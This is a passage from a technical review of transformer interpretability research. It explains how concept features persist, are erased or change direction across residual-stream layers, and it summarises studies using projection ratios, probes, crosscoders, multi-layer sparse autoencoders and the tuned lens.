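| Layer 11 amplifies | 1.5c | 1.5c | 3 | 0 |

Later layers could counteract dilution by amplifying the feature. If the norm triples between layers 10 and 20, the car feature has to grow from length 3 to length 9 to keep its share of 0.3. A feature that grows in proportion to the norm is therefore better evidence of active maintenance than one whose length stays constant, but it doesn't show which layers maintain the feature or whether any of them use it for something else.

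### Inheritance by a narrower feature

Layer 15 may combine "car" with other information into a narrower feature, such as "sports car". The new feature's direction could well contain part of the old one. For example, the sports-car direction might be 0.8c + 0.6s, where c is the unit vector for "car" and s is a unit vector at a right angle to it. If the model represents a sports car with strength 2, the dot product of that representation with c is 1.6, even if another layer has erased the original car feature.

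A trace of an earlier feature may remain because later blocks can reuse it, though no study described here has isolated this mechanism. A later block that responds to cars in general has weights along c. If "sports car" overlaps with c, the block will also respond to sports cars, without separate weights for them. The same would apply to "taxi" and "hearse".

The trace should then depend on the kind of car. If only the sports car feature keeps part of the earlier car direction, a Ferrari gives a reading of 1.6 at layer 20 and a family hatchback gives a reading of zero. Passive persistence would leave the same reading for both, provided that layer 10 detected them equally well. Averaging over many car passages could hide the difference. With one sports car in every four passages, the mean reading is 0.4, which looks like a general car feature that has become very weak. A similar pattern might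 also appear when a sparse autoencoder's general car latent doesn't activate on particular kinds of car, but that can be a property of the dictionary rather than of the model.

It can be hard to tell whether inheritance has taken place. If the model keeps "car" along c and adds "sporty" along s, the sum also points between the two, so the same vector could be either a sports-car feature with an inherited component along c or the sum of two separate features. We can distinguish these only if the two parts can vary independently, for instance if something removes the car feature while the sports-car feature keeps its component along c.

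### Chance overlap

The reading at layer 20 may be cross-talk rather than a trace of the car, because the stream at that layer contains many other features that overlap with c.

Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, positive or negative, which is 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions. If the rest of the stream points in a random direction relative to c, it contributes about 10/64 ≈ 0.16 to the reading at layer 10, where the norm is 10, and about 30/64 ≈ 0.47 at layer 20, where the norm is 30. The car feature, with length 3, is therefore about 19 times as large as this chance contribution at layer 10 and 6 times as large at layer 20. If a later layer has erased half of the feature, the factor at layer 20 falls to 3. The 0.3 that the slightly misdirected eraser left behind would be smaller than the typical chance contribution at layer 20.

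Dilution therefore makes a feature harder to read from the raw stream. The feature keeps the same length, but the other features grow, and so does their interference with the readout.

Real features do not point in random directions, and this can make the problem worse. Suppose a "road" feature of strength 5 has a dot product of 0.1 with c. It adds 0.5 to the reading whenever it is active. Since passages about cars often mention roads, they will score higher on average than other passages, even if nothing remains of what layer 10 wrote. Averaging over thousands of texts removes interference with a random sign, but it does not remove this bias. To check for it, the researcher would need to use texts that mention roads but not cars, or delete the car feature at layer 10 and see whether the reading at layer 20 falls. If the road feature is responsible, and the model does not compute it from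 the car feature, the reading should stay the same.

### What each mechanism predicts

The table below lists the expected results of three measurements at layer 20 if only one mechanism were active. The fixed-direction readout is the dot product of the raw stream with c. The researcher trains and tests the new probe at layer 20. For the ablation, the researcher deletes the car feature along c right after layer 10, runs the later layers as usual, and examines the trace at layer 20.

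| Mechanism | Fixed-direction readout | Retrained probe | Ablation after layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive persistence | About the same as at layer 10 | Works, along much the same direction | Trace disappears |
| Dilution | Same length, smaller share of the norm | Works, but less reliably if other features overlap | Trace disappears |
| Incomplete erasure | Smaller, and negative at some tokens | May find a remainder that c misses | Trace disappears, or turns negative if the eraser's output is held fixed |
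| Relay | Near zero if a layer has erased the original, otherwise unchanged | Works, and can use the new direction | Original and copy both disappear |
| Repeated writing | Grows over several layers | Works | Part remains if the layers work in parallel, nothing if they amplify |
| Inheritance | Positive only for some kinds of car | Works for those kinds, may fail for others | Trace weakens or disappears if the narrower feature depends on the car |
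| Chance overlap | Similar readings on suitable texts without cars | Fails, unless other features reveal the topic | No consistent change |

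## Do later layers erase what earlier layers wrote?

A transformer has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested in 2021 that some neurons and attention heads might perform "memory management", erasing what earlier layers wrote to free up space in the stream.

The evidence at the time consisted of hints in the weights. For example, some neurons had nearly opposite input and output weights, and some attention heads attended mainly to the current token and multiplied its vector by a matrix with large negative eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of −1 means the matrix turns some vector v into −v, so adding the head's output to the stream cancels v. But weights only show what a component would do given the right input, and Elhage and colleagues noted that such components might delete information only in some cases. In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues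 still described memory management as a hypothesis.

### One head in a four-layer model

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* tests the idea in GELU-4L, a small language model that Neel Nanda trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. The model has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, with eight attention heads in each and a residual stream of 512 dimensions.

To measure how much of a component's output remains in the stream, the researchers used the projection ratio

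PR(a, b) = a·b / ‖b‖²

where b is the component's output and a is the stream at some later point. Suppose b is 3c, the car feature from the earlier example. If the stream still has a component of 3 along c, the ratio is (3 × 3)/9 = 1. If only 0.36 is left, the ratio is 0.12. The formula can also identify the eraser, if a is the output of another component. A ratio of −1 then means that this component cancels b exactly.

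The researchers calculated these ratios for every head and MLP on 300 random samples of the training data. The clearest case was head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2). Its ratio rises to about 1 when L0H2 writes its output and stays there until the end of layer 1. Layer 2's attention block then reduces it to 0.12. Six of the block's eight heads write output that cancels L0H2's, together removing a median of 90.7 per cent of it.

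The amount removed varies a lot. In a quarter of cases, the six heads removed less than 70 per cent, and in another quarter they overshot, removing more than 112.8 per cent. An earlier version of *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* attributed most of this variation to the token's position in the text.

To test whether the six heads respond to L0H2's output or just write a nearly constant vector that happens to oppose it, the researchers subtracted that output only from the input that determines what the heads copy. The heads therefore still read from the same positions. The projection ratio after layer 2's attention block rose from 0.12 to 0.91, and the researchers estimated that about 85 per cent of the erasure in this layer depends on the heads reading what L0H2 wrote. The ratio then fell in later layers, which suggests that later components can also erase L0H2's output.

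This is good evidence that one part of a model can erase what another part wrote. It is weaker evidence about concepts such as "car", because L0H2 seems to carry information about position. The researchers were not sure what the head does, and did not establish whether later components use the space this erasure frees.

### How erasure misleads direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution estimates how much each component contributes to a prediction. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so researchers can apply the final normalisation and the matrix that produces the token scores, or logits, to each output separately to calculate how much it adds to each score. They often compare two candidate tokens by the difference between their logits.

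The method ignores what happens between the component and the end of the model. Suppose L0H2's output favours "bottom" over "top" by 2, and the erasing heads then remove 1.8 of this. The net effect is 0.2, but the method assigns 2 to L0H2 and −1.8 to the erasing heads. The total is correct, but someone looking for the most important components would pick out two large contributions that mostly cancel.

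The researchers found this cancellation in ordinary text. They compared the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 samples, which gave roughly 30,000 data points. The correlation between L0H2's contribution and the erasing heads' contribution was −0.70. The slope was −0.61, so the erasing heads cancelled about 61 per cent of L0H2's apparent contribution on average.

These figures include only the part of the erasing heads' output that comes from reading L0H2. In the earlier version, the researchers used the heads' whole output and the correlation was only −0.16, possibly because the heads also do many unrelated things. Someone applying the method in the usual way could easily miss the cancellation.

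The researchers also looked for tokens that L0H2's output happens to favour, and wrote a prompt for each one that made it the model's top prediction:

| Prompt | Top prediction | Second | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| A Python class named MyClass, with "def" on the next line | `__` | get | 3.02 |
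| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

Head L0H2 has a substantial share of the direct logit attribution on all four prompts. When the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its score hardly changed, while the scores of four other heads changed a great deal. L0H2 therefore promotes "bottom" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard, and its high score does not mean that it computed the answer.

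The prompts are weaker evidence of erasure than the correlation, because a head that always favoured "bottom" would give the same result even if no later head erased its output. The researchers also chose the tokens to produce misleading scores, so the examples do not show how often such scores occur. They recommend testing a component on prompts with different correct answers and using activation patching alongside direct logit attribution.

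### Why a low projection ratio does not mean the information is gone

The projection ratio measures only what remains along the original direction, so it also falls to 0 if the six heads move the information to a new direction. The earlier version of the GELU-4L study acknowledges that L0H2's output may have moved to another subspace. Hiding L0H2 from the erasing heads cannot rule this out, because heads also have to read information to move it.

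The projection ratio can also be low when the informative part of a head's output is unchanged. Suppose a head writes 10u + v when a passage is about a car and 10u − v when it is not, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. Only the sign of v carries information. If a later head removes 10u, the ratio falls to 1/101, or about 0.01. By this measure, the later head has erased 99 per cent of the output, but the stream still contains v or −v, which shows whether the passage is about a car. This could matter for L0H2, whose effect on the four prompts barely depended on the text. Most of its output may be a constant, which a later head could remove without destroying information.

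A high ratio can also mislead, since it may come from chance overlap with something a later layer wrote. Finding out what has survived requires training a new readout on the later layer.

### Words that lose their parts

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained new readouts at every layer of two larger models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They wanted to know how a model turns arbitrary pieces of words into something meaningful. For example, Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into the four tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

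They trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of mixed text to identify the current token, the next one or one of the three before it from the activation at a single position. They then tested the probes on names such as "Star Wars". At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy on both that token and the ones before it fell rapidly across the early layers. The same drop occurred at the last token of ordinary words that the model reads in several pieces, but not at "Star" or at other types of tokens.

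Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens as it builds a representation of the whole name or word. If so, a model could lose information about the tokens in "Aston Martin" as it forms the concept of a car. The loss at "Martin" would not remove "Aston" from the model, because later tokens can still attend to the position of "Aston".

The researchers also used the effect to look for the units that a model treats as words. They scored each sequence of tokens by how much the probability of the correct token fell between layers 1 and 9. Drops for tokens inside the sequence raised the score, and drops for tokens outside it lowered the score. In 500 Wikipedia articles, this method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9 per cent were words or names made of several tokens, and about 900 for Llama-3-8b, of which only 5 per cent were. For both models,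 it missed nearly all the words and names in the text, so the score is a poor detector even though the average pattern is clear.

These results complement the projection ratio because a probe trained at each layer can detect information that has moved to a new direction, as long as it remains linearly readable. But Feucht and colleagues did not look for a component that writes the negative of the token information. Their "erasure" is a drop in probe accuracy, which might also be caused by dilution or a change to a non-linear code.

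### Neurons that suppress their own input

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found neurons that seem to directly erase what earlier layers wrote. They studied the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and looked for neurons that respond to one to five specific tokens and almost nothing else. The largest model had 5,351 of these. One detects "weather" and promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which could plausibly come next, while it suppresses "weather" itself.

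Over 80 per cent of such neurons have output weights that lower the next-token scores of the tokens that activate them. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly removes the current token's identity, rather than letting later updates obscure it. But a neuron that lowers the score of "weather" might only make the model less likely to repeat the word, and the study does not measure how much information about the current token remains in the residual stream.

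Suppression is also common near the end of models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes late neurons that raise or lower the scores of related tokens. Those that lower scores typically come in later layers than those that raise them. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) finds that suppression neurons are densest in the final layers. These neurons may delete earlier features, but they may also rule out unsuitable tokens or adjust the model's confidence.

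Some of these neurons act only under certain conditions, as Elhage and colleagues had suspected. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a neuron that, judging by its weights, reduces the "again" direction when the stream contains evidence both for and against "again" as the next word. When the stream contains the negative of that direction, the neuron reduces that instead. The neurons may also differ from text to text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined the last-layer neurons in Pythia-160M that compensate for the loss of one attention head, and found that no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16 per cent of the tokens studied.

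### Larger models

Whole layers also show a pattern of erasure. Csordás and colleagues compared each layer's output with the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The earliest layers mostly strengthen what is already in the stream, but the rest of the first half tend to write against it. Around the middle, layers abruptly switch back to strengthening the stream. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds the same sequence in several models.

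*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of different layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), a layer's output tends to point partly opposite to that of the layer just before it. The cosine similarity between the two outputs averages about −0.2 and goes down to −0.4. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of each model. Layers further apart do not oppose each other in this way.

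Multiplying these cosine similarities by the length of the later output and dividing by the length of the earlier one gives the projection ratios. If both outputs are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means that the next layer removes 20 per cent of what the previous layer wrote. That is far less than the 90.7 per cent in GELU-4L, but it applies to entire layers and to nearly every token.

Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's output up and down before the next layer read it. The more they amplified it, the more strongly the next layer opposed it, so the later layer does respond to the earlier one. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of this opposition 5 per cent of the way through training, but it had begun to appear by 21 per cent.

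The next layer cancels some of what the previous layer wrote and strengthens other parts. Patrawala and colleagues used a matrix to approximate how the layer responds to small changes in its input, and examined the 50 directions in which the previous layer wrote most strongly. The responses clustered around −1, where the layer cancels the change completely, and around 0.5, where it adds half as much again. These directions account for a little over 15 per cent of the variance in the previous layer's output, and much of what happens to the rest is unknown.

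Patrawala and colleagues propose that this erasure happens because one layer writes several candidate features and the next, with more context, removes those that do not fit. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might remove the first two. At the word "jaguar", a layer might represent both the car and the animal until the next layer removes one of them. A sparse autoencoder trained on a single layer could not distinguish a feature that will last from one that the next layer is about to remove. Patrawala and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they find it puzzling that a model would erase information after only one layer could use it.

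These results do not replicate the GELU-4L study on a larger scale. In GELU-4L, L0H2's output survives a whole layer before other attention heads erase it. In the larger models, the opposition is between neighbouring layers and comes mostly from the MLPs, while the outputs of attention blocks tend to agree with one another. GPT-2 does not show the effect, although its design is similar to GELU-4L's. The findings are compatible, because averages over whole layers could hide a few heads that erase one another. But there is no reason to expect 90 per cent erasure of a typical feature in a large model, and none of these studies measures how much of a named concept later layers remove.

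### Models with a built-in erase step

In an ordinary transformer, a layer that wants to replace a feature has to work out how much of it is present and write the difference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Delta Learning*, build this calculation into the residual connection. Each attention or MLP block updates the stream h by

h_new = h + β(v − k·h)k

where k is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the block's output, v is a target value, and β, between 0 and 2, controls the size of the change. If k is the car direction c, the current reading is 3 and the target is 0.5, then β = 1 changes the reading to exactly 0.5, and β = 0.5 changes it to 1.75. Everything perpendicular to c stays the same. The update uses the raw stream, so it avoids the errors that an ordinary erasing neuron makes when the norm is unusual.

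Zhang and colleagues trained models of about 124 million parameters with and without the erase term, −β(k·h)k. The prediction error was 2.848 with the term and 2.861 without it, compared with 2.854 for an ordinary transformer. In a version with a larger residual stream, removing the term raised the error from 2.833 to 2.841. The erase term therefore seems to help models built with it, but the differences are small and each result comes from a single training run. These experiments also do not measure how much ordinary transformers erase.

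*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) and *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) also have an erase step, but it works across tokens instead of layers. It lets a model remove old content from a memory that it updates as it reads a text, so it doesn't directly affect whether a feature survives from layer 10 to layer 20. Attention Residuals, in which each layer reweights earlier outputs, reduces the need to erase. According to the formula in *Depth Memory* (2026), the weights are always positive, so a layer can nearly ignore an earlier output but cannot subtract it, and the output remains available to later layers.

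A model that can erase its stream may still leave large values in it. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) gave models one stream that every block could erase and a second, protected stream for the final prediction. The study looked at massive activations, a few coordinates with extremely large values that often appear at the first token. These appeared in the protected stream in models with 160 million and 290 million parameters, which suggests they are not only a side effect of using one stream for everything. In the larger model, the coordinate that was extremely large in the protected stream also stayed unusually large in the erasable one.

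## Does a concept keep the same direction from layer to layer?

A model may represent the concept of a car along one direction at layer 10 and another at layer 20. This change in a feature's direction from layer to layer is called feature drift. To measure it, researchers first have to decide when different directions at two layers represent the same feature.

### Same direction or same inputs

In *Transformer Visualization via Dictionary Learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) fitted one sparse dictionary to the residual stream at all layers, so a feature counts as the same at two layers only if it has the same direction at both. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with their crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that also covers several layers but gives each latent a separate vector at each layer. In a crosscoder, a feature counts as the same if it is active on the same inputs, even if its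 direction changes.

Suppose a model represents "car" along direction c at layer 10 and along a perpendicular direction w at layer 20, with strength 3 at both layers. A shared dictionary of directions needs two entries for this, one active at layer 10 and the other at layer 20. A crosscoder needs only one latent, with c as its decoder vector for layer 10 and w for layer 20.

Both definitions have a limitation. If a feature is defined by its direction, it cannot drift, because any change of direction makes it a different feature. Defining a feature as the set of inputs that activate it counts two features as one if they always occur together. For example, if every passage about cars also mentioned roads, a single latent could have the car direction at layer 10 and the road direction at layer 20, which would look like one feature drifting.

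### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder extends the two equations of a sparse autoencoder to n layers:

z = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + … + Eₙhₙ + b)

ĥₖ = Dₖz + bₖ

Each layer k has its own encoder matrix Eₖ and decoder matrix Dₖ, but all layers share the latent activations z. A latent therefore has one activation per token and a separate decoder vector for every layer. Training minimises

Σₖ ‖hₖ − ĥₖ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖ + … + ‖dᵢₙ‖)

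where dᵢₖ is the decoder vector of latent i at layer k. The first term penalises poor reconstruction at any layer. The second makes an active latent pay for each layer that it writes to, in proportion to the length of its decoder vector there.

If the penalty adds up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors, a latent with vectors of length 1 at five layers has a penalty of 5, the same as five separate latents with one such vector each. If the penalty instead used the length of all five vectors joined end to end, it would be only √5 ≈ 2.2, so spreading a latent over many layers would add much less to the penalty. Lindsey and colleagues recommend the sum for finding features specific to a layer, or for comparing the result with separate autoencoders.

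### Peaks and drift in an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of all 18 layers of a model, and a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer for comparison. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so much of what the stream contains is repeated from layer to layer. But at large training budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss as the separate autoencoders. They described these results as preliminary.

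The researchers then plotted the length of the decoder vectors for 50 randomly chosen latents. For most latents, the vector was longest at one layer and became shorter in the layers before and after it. The decline was sometimes sudden but often gradual, and many latents had sizeable decoder vectors at most or all layers.

Some of the decline after the peak may be due to dilution. The researchers normalised each layer's activations before training, so a feature that keeps its length while the residual stream grows would have a shorter decoder vector at each successive layer. Dilution cannot explain the gradual rise before the peak, but that rise could occur if several layers write the same feature to the stream.

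Most of 36 randomly chosen latents also changed direction substantially across layers, even where their decoder vectors stayed long, although each latent's vectors were still much more alike than chance would predict. One latent kept nearly the same direction wherever it was strong, while another persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues infer that residual connections do not just carry these features along passively, since that would leave their directions unchanged.

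Their evidence that MLPs relay features along a different axis comes from a crosscoder that read only the residual stream before an MLP and was trained to reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. Its latents fell into three groups: those present only in the stream, those present only in the MLP's output, and those present in both. For latents present in both, the two decoder vectors tended to point in similar directions, but the similarity was weak and varied widely.

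Such a relay would turn a feature's direction without removing anything. If the stream contains 3c and the MLP adds 1.5w, the car concept now lies along 3c + 1.5w, which is 27 degrees from c. A readout along c still gives 3.

The latents that appeared only in the output were often more abstract than their inputs. One responded to words that indicate uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents for individual words of this kind. This observation is anecdotal, but it is a reason to separate relayed features from new ones, because a direction that appears after an MLP may represent a new concept that depends on an earlier one.

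### Which layers a crosscoder latent depends on

A crosscoder latent may write to many layers but read from only a few. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *fmxcoders* with crosscoders of 16,384 latents each, trained on eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B.

They compared two measures. Norm coherence is the sum of a latent's decoder lengths over the eight layers, divided by the largest of them. It is 1 if the latent writes to only one layer and 8 if it writes to all of them equally. Functional coherence applies the same formula to what the latent reads:

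Sₖ = average of |z − z′ₖ| / z

functional coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₈) / (largest Sₖ)

Here z is the latent's normal activation, and z′ₖ is its activation when the researchers replace the input from layer k with zeros. In Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7, but functional coherence averaged about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that one or two layers effectively drive each latent.

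An average of 2 could also hide small contributions from all the layers. If masking one layer lowers a latent's activation by 80 per cent and masking any one of the other seven changes it by 10 per cent, functional coherence is (0.8 + 7 × 0.1)/0.8 ≈ 1.9. A latent that reads from one layer may still track a feature that exists in all eight. If the car feature persists unchanged, the encoder can detect it at any single layer and use that to reconstruct it at the others.

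The result weakens decoder vectors as evidence of drift. Suppose a latent detects "car" from layer 12 alone. Its decoder vector for layer 16 is then whatever best predicts the layer-16 residual stream when the latent is active. That includes the car feature, but also roads and anything else the model has inferred from the car by then. The vector can therefore point away from the layer-12 car direction even if the car feature's direction has not changed.

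It is unclear how far this applies to the 18-layer model. The crosscoders that Demou and colleagues tested limit the number of active latents and have no penalty on decoder length. That may be why these crosscoders' decoder lengths were nearly even across layers, while those in the 18-layer model had peaks. Lindsey and colleagues reported no comparable masking test.

### Training latents to use more layers

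Demou and colleagues propose a modified crosscoder, the fmxcoder, with two changes. The first concerns how the weights for different layers relate to one another. A standard crosscoder learns them independently, whereas an fmxcoder computes the encoder weight for coordinate j, latent i and layer k as

E(j, i, k) = trace(Aⱼ Bᵢ Cₖ)

where Aⱼ, Bᵢ and Cₖ are small matrices, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. The decoder has the same structure. Every latent uses the same Cₖ for layer k, so the weights for different layers can no longer vary freely.

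The other change is to hide layers during training. For each token, each layer's input has a 5 per cent chance of being set to zero, but the fmxcoder must still reconstruct every layer. A latent that relies on one layer fails whenever that layer is missing, so training favours latents that can use several. In Pythia-410M, combining the two changes roughly doubled functional coherence, but the shared structure alone did not raise it.

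The researchers also used the latents to classify texts in six tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story or the language of a passage. The table gives the average F1 score out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that belong to the category with the share of the category's texts that were flagged.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without hidden layers | fmxcoder with hidden layers |
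|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Both fmxcoders classified better than the standard crosscoder on every model and had lower reconstruction error. But the version trained without hidden layers classified best, and in Pythia-410M its functional coherence was no higher than the standard crosscoder's. So most of the improvement in classification must come from something other than latents that draw on more layers.

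Latents with high functional coherence seem more meaningful. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent for US states and cities scored 6.9, while latents for digits and closing brackets scored 1.0. Another language model judged 3,319 of the fmxcoder's latents to represent a shared meaning, compared with 405 of the standard crosscoder's. Demou and colleagues warn that this judge is not always reliable, and each result comes from a single training run. Training that penalizes reliance on one layer will also produce multi-layer latents whenever the data allow it, so the number of such latents is weak evidence of how many features the model itself carries across layers.

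### One set of directions for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) returned to the same-direction definition in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on the residual stream from every layer of a model, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. Each latent has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, so it can stay active from layer to layer only if its feature roughly keeps its direction. The researchers expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay active in later ones.

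To test this, they treated a latent's activations at one token as a distribution over layers. If a latent has activation 2 at layer 5 and 6 at layer 6, layer 5 gets a weight of 0.25 and layer 6 a weight of 0.75. The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active at only one layer, and grows as its activity spreads. They then calculated two ratios:

- **Spread across tokens:** the average variance of a latent's distribution when all tokens are pooled, divided by the variance for all latents and tokens together.
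- **Spread within a token:** the average variance for one latent at one token, divided by the average variance for one latent when all tokens are pooled.

In a 12-layer model, the total variance is 11.9 if overall activity is spread evenly across the layers. The first two rows of the table illustrate the difference with invented latents, and the last row gives the results for the Pythia models.

| Behaviour of the latent | Spread across tokens | Spread within a token |
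|---|---|---|
| Equally active from layer 3 to layer 12 at every token | 69% | 100% |
| Active only at layer 3 for half the tokens and only at layer 9 for the rest | 76% | 0% |
| Measured by Lawson and colleagues | 54–88% | about 1–10% |

The measured latents resemble the second row far more than the first. Over 10 million tokens, a typical latent was active at many layers, but at any one token it was usually active at only one or a few. A car latent might respond at layer 3 when the text contains the word "car", and at layer 9 when the model has to infer the car from "engine" and "garage".

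A latent can stay active across a few layers and still have a low ratio. In the 12-layer example, a latent that is equally active at three neighbouring layers has a variance of 0.67. If its variance across all tokens is 8.25, as in the first row, the ratio is 8 per cent. The results therefore rule out latents that usually stay active through most of the model, but are compatible with latents that stay active for a few layers in a row.

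Such a run could end because the feature drifts away from the latent's vector or is erased. It could also end because of the autoencoder, which rescales every activation before encoding it and keeps only the 32 strongest latents at each layer. If a car feature keeps its direction but becomes a much smaller share of the residual stream, its latent may fall out of the top 32 and be set to zero even though the feature is still there.

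### What the tuned lens changed

If changing directions are the problem, it should help to translate each layer into a common set of directions first. Lawson and colleagues did this with the tuned lens, a method that Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. It learns a map for each layer,

x′ = x + Wx + b

where x is the layer's activation, and W and b are the learned matrix and offset. Training adjusts them so that decoding x′ with the model's own output weights gives nearly the same next-token prediction as the full model. The researchers applied these maps, trained in advance, to the activations before passing them to the autoencoder.

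They expected latents to be active at more layers. The relative spread within a token increased only modestly. The spread across tokens fell to between 37 and 41 per cent of the total, so each latent was active over a narrower range of layers. Part of the increase within a token may be arithmetic, because the relative spread is a ratio with the spread across tokens as its denominator. If the denominator falls from 70 to 40 per cent of a fixed total, the ratio rises by three quarters even if nothing changes at individual tokens.

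The tuned lens is an imperfect test of drift. Its maps can rotate an activation, but they are trained only to predict the next token. A map could do that well and still leave the car feature pointing in different directions at different layers, so the small effect doesn't show that drift is unimportant.

### Seventeen concepts in 29 models

Another approach does without a dictionary. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, estimated the directions of 17 concepts, including negation, sarcasm and urgency, from pairs of passages. In each pair, one passage expresses the concept and the other, on the same topic, is meant not to. There were about 250 pairs per concept, all written by language models. At each layer, the concept's direction is

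u = (h̄₊ − h̄₋) / ‖h̄₊ − h̄₋‖

where h̄₊ is the average activation at the last token of the passages that express the concept, and h̄₋ is the average for the others.

Henry did this for 493 combinations of model and concept, using 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. For each combination, Henry divided the model's depth into regions around the layers where the two sets of passages were furthest apart, relative to the variation within each set. Each combination had 2.2 regions on average. A Geometric Evolution Map records how the direction changes across one region.

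The absolute cosine similarity between the directions at a region's first and last layers averaged 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees. The similarity was below 0.5 in 91.5 per cent of combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4 per cent. The direction changed substantially in every model, with average cosines ranging from 0.103 in GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B.

Two estimates of the same direction would also differ somewhat, because each comes from a limited number of passages. To measure this error, Henry split the pairs in half, estimated the direction at one layer from each half, and took the cosine between the two estimates. The cosine averaged 0.970 in seven models but only 0.760 in an eighth, Gemma 2 2B. Henry advises against drawing conclusions about this family of models from 250 pairs.

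Henry acknowledges that the control did not measure error at the region's first layer, which is likely to be noisier than the layer it used, where the concept is easiest to separate. If the errors at the first and last layers were independent and the last layer was as reliable as the control, noise alone could lower the cosine to 0.285 only if the estimates from the two halves at the first layer had a cosine below 0.1, which is hardly any agreement. That much noise is conceivable at the very start of a model, where the last token's representation contains little information about the passage, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result.

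The average also depends on where the regions begin and end, because wider regions give lower cosines. In 113 of the 493 combinations, a single region covered essentially the whole model. The largest change from one layer to the next within a region depends much less on the region's width. The cosine for this step averaged 0.62, an angle of about 52 degrees.

Henry describes the direction as settling by the end of a region. In the 598 regions that end before the model's last layer, the direction at the end of the region had an average cosine of 0.828 with the direction one layer later. That is an angle of about 34 degrees, so "settled" means only that the direction is turning more slowly.

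The study needs outside confirmation. Henry is its only author and credits Claude, Anthropic's language model, with substantial help in designing and validating the analysis and writing the paper. Henry's companion papers use the same passages and largely the same models, so they are not independent replications. In the second version, from August 2026, Henry also withdraws several claims made in May, including the claim that the layer just after a region is a particularly good place to remove a concept. When Henry compared that layer with others at a similar depth, and removed the concept at the same number of layers, it did better in only 53.3 per cent of combinations, which is no better than chance.

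### A rotation that many concepts share

If all concept directions rotated together, a researcher could estimate the rotation once and correct for it. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) reports such a shared rotation in small models. Oskin trained nine 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small that differed only in random seed, and analysed the five that trained successfully.

For each pair of neighbouring layers, Oskin found the rotation that best fits how activations change, using about 250,000 token positions and no information about concepts. Applying this rotation to a set of concept directions at one layer predicted their directions at the next with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Assuming the directions stayed the same gave an R² of 0.76. The directions turned by about 29 degrees per layer. A rotation fitted on some texts worked nearly as well on others.

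This qualifies the earlier finding that neighbouring layers have very similar activations. The cosine of 29 degrees is 0.87, so two layers can look similar even though their concept directions have turned noticeably. The changes add up over several layers. If every layer turned the directions by 29 degrees in a way unrelated to the earlier turns, their cosine with the original directions would be about 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.76 after two layers and 0.26 after ten.

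A layer can rotate directions even though all it does is add its output to the stream. Take two perpendicular directions, c and w. Suppose the layer adds 0.55w for every unit of c that it reads, and subtracts 0.55c for every unit of w. Then

c becomes c + 0.55w

w becomes w − 0.55c

Both directions have turned by 29 degrees and are still perpendicular. Oskin approximates each layer's output as Ah, where A is a matrix and h is the residual stream, so the new stream is h + Ah. The turn comes from the part of A that rotates rather than stretches, which makes up about as large a share of A as it would in a random matrix. The rotation may therefore serve no purpose of its own and arise only because nothing in training keeps a concept on the same axis.

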